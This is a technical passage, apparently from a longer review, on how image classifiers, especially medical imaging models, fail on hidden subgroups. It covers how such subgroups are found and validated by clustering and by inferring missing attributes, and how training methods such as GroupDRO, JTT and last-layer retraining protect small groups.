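- *Different features.* The signs of the rare form may be fainter than those of the common one, or unlike them, so what the model learns from the majority doesn't carry over.
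- *Noisier labels.* If annotators often miss the rare form, the model learns to miss it too.
- *A missing cue.* The rare form lacks a spurious cue, such as a drain, that the model relies on.

They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broad classes of five, to study the effects of rarity and label noise separately. They trained a network on the broad labels only. In some broad classes, accuracy on the worst subclass was over 30 points below the class average. Shuffling the subclass names within each broad class reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average, so chance explains only part of the spread.

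They then removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they instead gave a quarter of the dolphins a random wrong label, accuracy on dolphins fell to 73%. For mountains, accuracy fell from 90% to 71% with fewer examples and to 73% with wrong labels.

For medical images, radiologists labelled the subgroups, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared the model's results on each with its overall result:

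| Task | Subgroup and its share of the class | Likely cause | Result on subgroup | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Cervical fractures, 13% | Few examples | Sensitivity 91.1% | 98.1% |
| Hip fracture | Subtle fractures, 6% | Faint features, few examples | Sensitivity 90.0% | 98.1% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | Degenerative joint disease, 43% | Noisy labels, faint features | AUROC 0.76 | 0.91 |
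| Abnormal bone or joint | Metal implants, 11% | None | AUROC 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Pneumothorax | No chest drain, 20% | Missing cue | AUROC 0.77 | 0.87 |

A subgroup's size does not reliably predict how well the model does on it. Degenerative joint disease was the most common abnormality, but only 60% of the X-rays showing it were labeled "abnormal". Metal implants were much rarer and had less accurate labels than fractures, but metal is bright and hard to miss on an X-ray.

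The pneumothorax result came instead from a radiologist who looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. At a threshold where the model wrongly flagged half of the negative films, it found 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without. The missing drain probably explains only part of this gap, because untreated cases were also rarer in the data and are often subtle enough for radiologists to miss.

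In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) built three of these causes into chest X-ray classifiers on purpose, one at a time, to see which failures clustering can find. They

- made side views only 2% of the training films with an enlarged heart,
- flipped 30% of the labels on frontal films with an abnormal finding, and
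- linked tubes and other support devices to the absence of pneumothorax.

They then clustered the test films and checked how many of the ten most typical films in a cluster belonged to the sabotaged subgroup. With image embeddings alone, the share was 62% for the rare side views, compared with 30% among all the model's errors. For the misleading cue it was 57%, compared with 47%. For noisy labels both shares were 67%, so clustering did not help. These modest gains somewhat overstate how well clustering worked, because Liu and colleagues scored only the best of up to five clusters.

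### What coarse labels do to the clusters

Clustering can find a subgroup only if its vectors lie apart from the rest of the class. Long training may remove this separation, because it draws all the vectors of a class towards one point, an effect called neural collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how much subgroup structure survives.

In one experiment, researchers merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The model's representation vectors collapsed into five clusters, but inside each cluster the two original classes still formed separate clumps, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

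To measure how much information was left, they reduced the vectors of each merged class to two dimensions and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They then trained a new output layer on the ten resulting groups. It classified the CIFAR-10 test images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

Subgroups of a disease, however, can look much more alike than a ship and a cat. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used the natural broad classes of CIFAR-100, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though buses and trains remained distinguishable from the two-wheelers. The structure also depends on the network, since DenseNet showed it on the merged CIFAR-10 classes but VGG did not. Each original class made up half of its merged CIFAR-10 class, so the experiment doesn't show whether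 a subgroup making up only 5% of a class would still form its own cluster.

Clustering medical images gave similarly mixed results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the last-layer vectors of each class and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. For pneumothorax, 17% of the films in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so an auditor would have found the untreated cases by clustering alone. For the bone and joint films, the two clusters contained almost the same mix of abnormalities, although the model performed much better on some abnormalities than on others.

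### Minority collapse

When whole classes are rare, a theory predicts how training distorts the representation. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, simplify a network by keeping only the output layer and treating the training vectors $h_{k,i}$ as free variables, as if the rest of the network could place each example anywhere. Training then amounts to minimising

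$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \mathcal{L}(W h_{k,i}, y_k)$$

with limits on the average squared length of the vectors $h_{k,i}$ and of the class weights $w_k$ (the rows of $W$). Here $n_k$ is the number of examples of class $k$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss.

If all classes are the same size, the solution is neural collapse. If some classes have $n_A$ examples each and the others only $n_B$, the large classes dominate the sum, so the best solution puts wide angles between their weights and moves the weights of the rare classes closer together. When the ratio $R = n_A/n_B$ exceeds some threshold, the weights of all the rare classes become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The difference in scores between two rare classes $k$ and $k'$ is then $(w_k - w_{k'}) \cdot h = 0$ for every input, so the model can't distinguish them.

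Fang and colleagues proved this only in the limit of infinite $R$ and found the finite threshold numerically. Hong and Ling later derived the exact threshold for a closely related model in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023). They also proved that the distortion fades as the dataset grows at a fixed ratio. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the result to contrastive learning, which trains a representation by pulling similar examples together and pushing others apart.

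Real networks show minority collapse, but complete collapse can take extreme imbalance. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with seven large classes and three rare ones, the rare classes' weights merged when each large class had 5,000 images and each rare class had one.

Accuracy on rare classes can fall before that point. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues kept five images in each rare CIFAR-10 class and increased the large classes from five images each to 5,000. Test accuracy on the rare classes fell, in some settings to below 10%, although their training images had not changed.

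In theory, a simple remedy is to average the loss within each class first and then across classes, as in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). This weights each example by $1/n_k$, where $n_k$ is the number of examples in its class. The paper proves that the optimum then has equal angles between all classes, however unequal their sizes. The proof covers only the training optimum, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on five images of a class will recognise a sixth.

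Minority collapse concerns rare classes that have their own labels, not unlabelled subgroups. If "pneumothorax" is a rare class, its weights can merge with those of another rare class, but untreated pneumothorax has no separate weights to merge. In these simplified models, all training examples of a class also end up at the same point, so the untreated cases would be classified exactly as well as the treated ones. The theory therefore can't explain why a model misses untreated cases on new films. A developer also can't weight a subgroup's examples by $1/n$ without knowing which examples belong to it.

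### Clusters that perform worse than any recorded group

Some research focuses on finding such subgroups automatically. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether subgroups found by clustering reveal larger failures than subgroups defined by patient records. They trained one classifier to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, an extended version of CheXpert, and another to detect malignant lesions in skin images.

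They described each image by the classifier's prediction and an embedding from CLIP, a general model of images and text. They then grouped the images into 15 clusters with a mixture of Gaussians, without using the true labels or any patient data.

One test of the method, in which the answer was known, used X-rays with two added marks, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. Both marks were more common on X-rays showing an enlarged heart, so the classifier learned to rely on them. An auditor who knew only about the lines would have seen a small part of the resulting difference in accuracy. The clusters revealed the much larger difference caused by the tag, although the method had no information about either mark.

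On the unaltered X-rays, the model was about 90% accurate on most clusters but below 60% on some, lower than on any group based on patient records. Among the skin images, it was 5% accurate on one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. Since at most 17 of the roughly 700 errors could be missed cancers, the model called at least 680 or so benign lesions malignant.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, repeated the X-ray analysis with more measures and statistical tests. They compared 15 clusters with 17 groups from the records, such as men, patients over 60, and films taken from the front:

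| | 15 clusters | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61–92% | 80–94% |
| Sensitivity | 10–98% | 39–60% |
| AUROC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with a significant difference in sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

The clusters therefore differ much more than the recorded groups do, but part of this difference comes from how the method forms them. The cluster with 61% accuracy has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, so the model classified almost all of its films as positive. Its accuracy is roughly the share of those positive predictions that were right. Splitting the films by the model's prediction would produce a similar gap without revealing any new kind of patient. Likewise, a cluster made up mostly of negative predictions will have a low sensitivity.

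Bissoto and colleagues report that high prediction scores define this cluster, and they argue that disease frequency alone can't explain the gaps because sensitivity and AUROC also differ. But selecting films by prediction score also changes sensitivity, and this was the only cluster whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining films.

Clusters from the classifier's own representation have a related problem. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted skin images into seven clusters by their vectors in a ResNet-18. They measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and found higher scores in clusters with more cancer. But the Brier score depends partly on how common cancer is in a cluster. In one cluster, 18.55% of lesions were malignant and the Brier score was 0.1506.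 Giving every image in that cluster a probability of 18.55% would produce almost the same score, $0.1855 \times 0.8145 = 0.1511$.

The model's AUROC within this cluster was 0.62, so it could barely tell malignant from benign lesions there. Some drop in AUROC is expected, because images with similar vectors get similar scores and are harder to rank than images from a varied dataset. A low AUROC within a cluster is a reason to look at the images, but it doesn't prove that they form a distinct subgroup.

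### Confirming a subgroup on fresh data

An algorithm that searches for groups on which a model performs badly can seem to find some even if there are none. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on every kind of film, and an auditor forms 100 random groups of 50 films each. The chance that the model is at most 86% accurate on at least one group is about 70%. The worst group will usually look better on new films, because part of its poor result was bad luck.

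To avoid this, an auditor can fix the rule that assigns films to groups and then measure accuracy on films not used to choose it. Bissoto and colleagues did this in both studies. In 2026, they fitted the clusters on 22,263 validation films, assigned 22,281 separate test films to them, and compared each cluster with all the other test films. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

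How the data is split also matters. Collections of chest X-rays often contain several films of the same patient. The one that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used for pneumothorax, for example, has 112,120 films of 30,805 patients. If the same patient's films are in both sets, the second set is not fully independent of the first. A test set from the same hospital also can't show whether the failure occurs elsewhere.

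Before a hospital can act on a replicated cluster, it needs a description of that cluster. For each cluster, Bissoto and colleagues looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common in it. Clusters were most strongly associated with how the film was taken, such as its angle, and less strongly with sex and ethnicity. These attributes did not explain all the differences in performance. Two clusters with similar profiles differed by 6 points in accuracy, and two others by 24 points in sensitivity, though one of the two sensitivity estimates had a margin of error of 18 points.

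A description can also fit a cluster without being a reliable guide to who is at risk. In a cluster that Bissoto and colleagues describe as men with a high body mass index (BMI), the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. They suggest referring such patients for manual assessment. But sensitivity was 48% for all men and 47% for all patients with a BMI above 40, compared with 47% for the whole test set. The model may still do worse on men with a high BMI, but checking this requires testing all of them, including those in other clusters.

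Another useful check is to repeat the search with a different feature extractor. Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on medical images and text. The gaps were about as large, but the groups changed. Four of the 15 clusters were associated with lung disease, whereas none had been with CLIP. A badly performing cluster with many pacemakers appeared both times (76% accuracy with CLIP, 73% with BiomedCLIP), which makes it more credible than a cluster that appears only once.

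They then retrained the classifier with group-robust training, which prioritizes the group with the worst results, and used membership in the pacemaker cluster as the group label. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on films with a pacemaker. Only 200 test films had pacemaker annotations, so a gain of this size could be due to chance.

### Why age and sex may miss the subgroup

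Medical studies usually check age and sex because hospitals record them, but these attributes may have little to do with why a model fails. In the earlier example, the model is 97% accurate on the common form of a disease and 60% accurate on the rare form. If the rare form makes up 6% of men's cases and 4% of women's, accuracy is 94.8% for men and 95.5% for women. An audit by sex would show this 0.7-point difference but not the 37-point difference between the two forms.

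An attribute such as sex can also stand in for something else. Bissoto and colleagues cite earlier research in which differences between men and women on chest X-rays often came from tubes and other support devices. In such cases, an auditor who considered only sex would look for the wrong remedy.

The clusters in these studies mostly mixed demographic groups. Masroor and colleagues measured the purity of the clusters, where 1 means that each category has a cluster almost to itself. Purity was 0.49 for sex and 0.22 for age in one set of skin images, and 0.10 for skin type in another. These numbers are hard to compare, because purity tends to be lower for attributes with more categories. The clusters still differed by age, with 76% of patients over 60 in the cluster with the most cancer, compared with 21% in the cluster with none.

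Combining attributes gives more specific groups, but the groups quickly become small. In Masroor and colleagues' experiments, combining sex with four age bands split a test set of about 1,000 images into eight groups. More detailed records don't always help. In the skin images that Bissoto and colleagues used in 2025, the clusters matched recorded features such as a lesion's colour and area quite well, but dividing the images by those features did not reveal the large differences in accuracy.

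Comparing results across recorded attributes still reveals some failures. In the 2026 X-ray study, accuracy was 80% for patients with fluid in the lungs, compared with 87% overall. The model also found 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall, but raised more false alarms. Developers often don't report even these basic checks. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 19% of AI medical devices approved in the United States come with results by age group, and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity.

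### Auditing without patient records

Sometimes the attributes are missing altogether, because a hospital doesn't store them with its images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, propose a method called CAPRA that estimates them from the image. For each attribute, such as age band or image quality, a separate model predicts the probability of every possible value. These predictions can be overconfident, so CAPRA corrects them on a small set of images with known attributes:

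$$q_v = (1 - \lambda)\, p_v + \lambda\, C_{\hat v, v}$$

Here $p_v$ is the predicted probability of value $v$ after temperature scaling, $\hat v$ is the most likely value, and $C_{\hat v, v}$ is based on how often images with that prediction have the value $v$. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a patient being over 65, but only 70% of its "over 65" predictions were right in the small set. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the corrected probability is 80%. CAPRA then estimates the classifier's error for each value of each attribute, weighting images by these probabilities.

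Li, Li and colleagues tested CAPRA on retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy differed most between age bands for the retina (18.2 points) and between body parts for skin lesions (50.3 points). They included groups with as few as 20 images, for which even plain accuracy can have a margin of error of 22 points, so part of the 50.3-point gap may be noise.

On the retinal images, CAPRA's groups agreed with the true age bands 83.3% of the time, compared with about 37% for two methods that cluster without named attributes. This comparison favours CAPRA because it had learned to predict age and the other methods had not. On chest X-rays, one of the clustering methods matched the direction of the X-ray beam 84.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for CAPRA.

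Li, Li and colleagues also added CAPRA's groups to five group-robust training methods on three datasets, and worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. The best result on skin images rose from 39.1% to 49.4%. The exception was the strongest method on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%.

Most of the benefit on retinal images came once 2–5% of the images had known attributes, so the small set need not be expensive. But someone must first choose which attributes to record. CAPRA could reveal the failure on untreated pneumothorax only if those attributes included whether each patient had a chest drain.

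## Training methods that protect small subgroups

Group-robust training, which raised worst-group accuracy in most of the CAPRA tests, changes the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all $n$ examples. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples with an average loss of $L_g$, the overall average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g,$$

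so a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data has a weight of only 0.05. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.10 on both the common and the rare form of a disease. Model B has a loss of 0.04 on the common form and 1.10 on the rare one, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 33%. Model B's average loss is $0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 1.10 = 0.093$, so ordinary training prefers it.

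*Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classes in a plane, each with a common and a rare subgroup. A horizontal line would separate the classes almost perfectly, but ordinary training produces a diagonal line that works for the common subgroups and misclassifies both rare ones.

### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

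$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. By this standard, model A scores 0.10 and model B 1.10, so model A wins. Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore give every group a weight $q_g$ and adjust the weights gradually. At each step, the algorithm computes

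$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

and then updates the model on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move.

Take model B as the starting point, with equal weights and $\eta = 1$. The common form's weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.10} = 0.55$ and the rare form's becomes $0.5 \times e^{1.10} = 1.50$. Dividing by their sum gives 0.27 and 0.73. If the model's losses then change as follows, the next two updates give:

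| Update | Loss, common form | Loss, rare form | New weight, rare form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

At the third update the common form has the higher loss, so the rare form's weight starts to fall.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and the need for regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to test the method. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land. The researchers also trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.

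With standard settings, GroupDRO had no effect on CelebA. A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and once all training losses are near zero there is no worst group left to prioritise. The failure appears only on new images. GroupDRO worked well once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

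| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training worse. When a model can't fit all the training data, minimizing the average loss sacrifices accuracy on the rare group, because errors on so few examples add the least to the average.

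Tiny groups remain easy to overfit. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger $C$ overcompensated and hurt performance on the large groups.

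A simpler option is to sample every group equally often. This came close to GroupDRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, it scored 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and GroupDRO (77.7%). Equal sampling uses fixed weights, which don't adjust for how hard each group is to learn.

### GEORGE: clusters as groups

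GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called GEORGE that replaces these labels with clusters:

1. Train an ordinary model and compute the vector of every training example.
2. Within each class, reduce the vectors to a few dimensions and cluster them. An automatic score chooses the number of clusters, and a further splitting step looks for small clusters that the first pass missed.
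3. Train a new model with GroupDRO, using the clusters as groups.

The clusters are likely to be informative because the output layer would be equally accurate on two subgroups of a class if their vectors had the same distribution. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the distributions differ, though the subgroups may not form distinct clusters.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2%, about half the gain GroupDRO achieves with the true groups. In every run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but other images could make up most of that cluster. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, only about a quarter of the gain with the true groups. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered vectors from a large pretrained image model, the CelebA result reached 87.3%. The pretrained vectors worked less well on the other datasets,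 so which representation works better depends on the task.

GEORGE did not help on skin lesions, and neither did GroupDRO with the true subgroup labels. AUROC on the lesions that had needed a biopsy was 0.875 with ordinary training, 0.876 with GEORGE and 0.875 with GroupDRO. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subgroups that a model gets wrong because they are rare from those that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Reweighting can help with rare subgroups, but it can't remove an overlap between classes.

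### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's own mistakes to find the examples that need more weight. Their method, JTT, trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. It then trains a new model on

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of times each example in the error set counts. The limit on the first round of training matters, because a model that has memorised everything makes no mistakes to collect.

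On Waterbirds, JTT's error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. More than half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, which fit the misleading pattern but belong to the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each example in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and which individual images it selects seems to matter little.

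Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive when errors reveal a minority. Suppose a misleading cue agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of the training data, and the early model follows the cue on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of examples. The minority's share of the error set is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

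With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%, although the minority makes up only 5% of the data. But if the minority is easy to learn, the early model classifies it correctly and the error set doesn't include it.

Wrong labels weaken this signal. Suppose that 5% of the labels in this two-class example are wrong at random. A model that follows the cue disagrees with the labels of both wrongly labelled majority examples and correctly labelled minority examples. These two groups then each make up about 42% of the error set, and JTT upweights both by the same $\lambda$. Automatic label cleaning makes the opposite mistake when it deletes rare but correctly labelled examples because the model misclassifies them.

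JTT also needs some group labels to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first round. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. With only 119 labelled validation images, however, JTT still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds.

### Retraining only the output layer

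GroupDRO, GEORGE and JTT all retrain the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) shows that this is often unnecessary. Its method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the feature extractor $g$ of an ordinary model, discards the output layer, and fits a new one on a small held-out set with equal-sized groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

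As a toy example, suppose the vector has two numbers: body, which is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background, which is 1 for water and −1 for land. If the output layer computes body + 3 × background and predicts "waterbird" when the result is positive, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2 and gets the wrong label. Retraining on balanced data moves the background's weight towards zero, because the background there carries no information about the type of bird. The same waterbird then scores about 1 and gets the right label.

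The output layer can be at fault even when the representation contains the information needed to classify the image. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds images with plain grey. A model trained on the original images had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% on the grey images, close to the 95.5% of a model trained only on grey ones. A model trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water still reached 94%.

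These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and that may explain much of their success. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, with an easy digit on top as the misleading cue and a harder image below that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training data, a new output layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked if the lower image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck, because the representation itself was inadequate.

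DFR retrains only the output layer, so it doesn't change the vectors or the density around each image of a waterbird on land. Yet the error rate in the worst group drops from about 25% to 7%. These errors depended on the position of the output layer's decision boundary, so no one could have predicted the improvement from density alone.

### What the gains cost

The original studies all compared their methods with ordinary training, but their baselines differ by up to 12 points, so the changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows:

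| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 63.7% → 91.4% | 97.0% → 93.5% | 47.8% → 88.9% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| GEORGE | None | 63.3% → 76.2% | 97.3% → 95.7% | 40.3% → 53.7% | 95.7% → 94.6% |
| JTT | Validation | 72.6% → 86.7% | 97.3% → 93.3% | 47.2% → 81.1% | 95.6% → 88.0% |
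| DFR | Validation | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

Average accuracy fell every time because the misleading cue does help on most images. CelebA's test set has 19,962 images, so JTT's 7.6-point drop means about 1,500 more errors. If blond men are as rare there as in training, JTT classified only about 60 more of them correctly. A method with this effect is worthwhile only if errors on the small group are much more harmful than other errors, as they may be when a pneumothorax goes untreated.

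Newer methods achieve similar results with fewer labels. Garg and colleagues train separate outputs for the easy and hard examples of each class, without using group labels, even for tuning. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, though average accuracy on CelebA was again low, at 88.4%.

### Choosing the wrong groups

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) show why rebalancing training data by sex can fail to fix a model that does worse on women. For one task, detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, they selected training films so that the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of films for one sex and 80% for the other. The model learned to use the pacemaker, and its accuracy differed between the sexes by 11.6 points on validation films with the same pattern.

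Reweighting the sexes can't remove this pattern. Under any such weights, the pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 80–95% of the weighted data, compared with 50% of the test set. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowers the match rate to 50%.

Alloula and colleagues repeated the experiment with coloured digits, CelebA and online comments. The table averages results across all four datasets and two methods, GroupDRO and equal sampling. "Attribute S" is the attribute whose groups visibly differ in model accuracy, such as sex in the X-rays.

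| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse S group | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Attribute S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Misleading cue and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Misleading cue, label and S | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Forming groups based on the pacemaker was therefore the best way to help the worse-off sex. The small losses from grouping by S are within the variation between runs here, but this grouping lowered overall AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments. Errors in the group labels did less damage than grouping by the wrong attribute. Even with noise in half of the cue and diagnosis labels, accuracy on the worse S group was 74.1%. Splitting useful groups more finely made little difference.

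Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar tolerance for incorrect groups on CelebA. They replaced sex with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Alloula and colleagues studied only misleading cues, and they knew what each cue was because they had introduced it themselves. A hospital usually notices a performance gap between subgroups first and then has to work out the cause.

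### Training on hidden cohorts

When the cause of a subgroup's errors is unknown, training methods may be able to use clusters of similar-looking images (hidden cohorts) as groups instead. Masroor and colleagues identified the seven clusters of skin images in a ResNet-18 for this purpose. They applied six existing training methods to hidden cohorts in three medical datasets, and compared the results with those of the same methods using groups defined by age, sex or skin type.

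The cohorts gave better results with five of the six methods, even though the evaluation used the demographic groups. With the best method, the average AUROC of the worst demographic group rose from 0.851 to 0.869, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067. With a method called FaMI, the gap grew from 0.095 to 0.106.

Masroor and colleagues prove that the worst cohort's loss is an upper limit on the loss of any demographic group, assuming that each group consists of whole cohorts. But the cohorts they form by clustering mix men and women almost evenly. If a cohort is half men and half women, with a loss of 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women, the cohort's loss is 0.4, which is lower than the men's loss. The proof therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

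The results also depend on the clustering. On the skin images, seven cohorts worked better than three, five or nine for most comparisons, and vectors from two general-purpose image models gave larger gaps between groups than those from the ResNet-18. Hidden cohorts are a reasonable option when the cause of a failure is unknown, but a grouping unrelated to the cause can make a model slightly worse, as happened with Alloula and colleagues' random groups.

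### Too few examples to tune or calibrate

Tuning is unusually easy on Waterbirds because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in its validation set. If 23% of the set's 1,199 images are of waterbirds, as in training, about 140 show a waterbird on land, more than twice as many as in the much larger training set. DFR fits its output layer on the validation set, so part of its advantage may come from having more examples of the rare group.

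Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested GroupDRO and DFR with little data and with the misleading cue still present in the validation set. There were too few minority examples to choose settings reliably. An automatic tool for finding the groups also worked poorly when group sizes were very unequal. Methods based on explaining the model's decisions generally did better than GroupDRO and DFR. The most consistent one, which Bender helped develop, adds altered copies of training images to break the link between cue and label.

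Retraining the output layer on the original training data requires no extra examples, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that it worked less well than using held-out data. A likely reason is that the network has already memorised the training images, so their vectors are more cleanly separated than those of new images. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the feature extractor on one part of the training data and the output layer on the rest. This method performed at least as well as GroupDRO and JTT on standard benchmarks, but splitting the data leaves fewer rare examples in each part.

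Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the model's uncertainty is right for that group. Some systems output a set of possible classes, with a threshold chosen so that the set contains the true class at a stated rate. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) found that an ordinary model's sets contained the true class for 89% of all test images but 51% of those in the worst group. Giving each group its own threshold closed most of this gap for every training method tested. But this requires knowing each new image's group and having enough examples from that group to set its threshold. With 20 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold depends on the two images whose true class gets the lowest scores.

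## Several distribution shifts at once

Groups defined by several uncommon attributes become very small. Suppose 10% of 100,000 training films show a child, 10% come from a portable machine and 10% show a patient lying on one side. Each attribute appears in 10,000 films, which is plenty. But if the attributes are independent, only $0.1^3 \times 100{,}000 = 100$ films have all three. If 5% of films are abnormal, only about five of those 100 will be abnormal.

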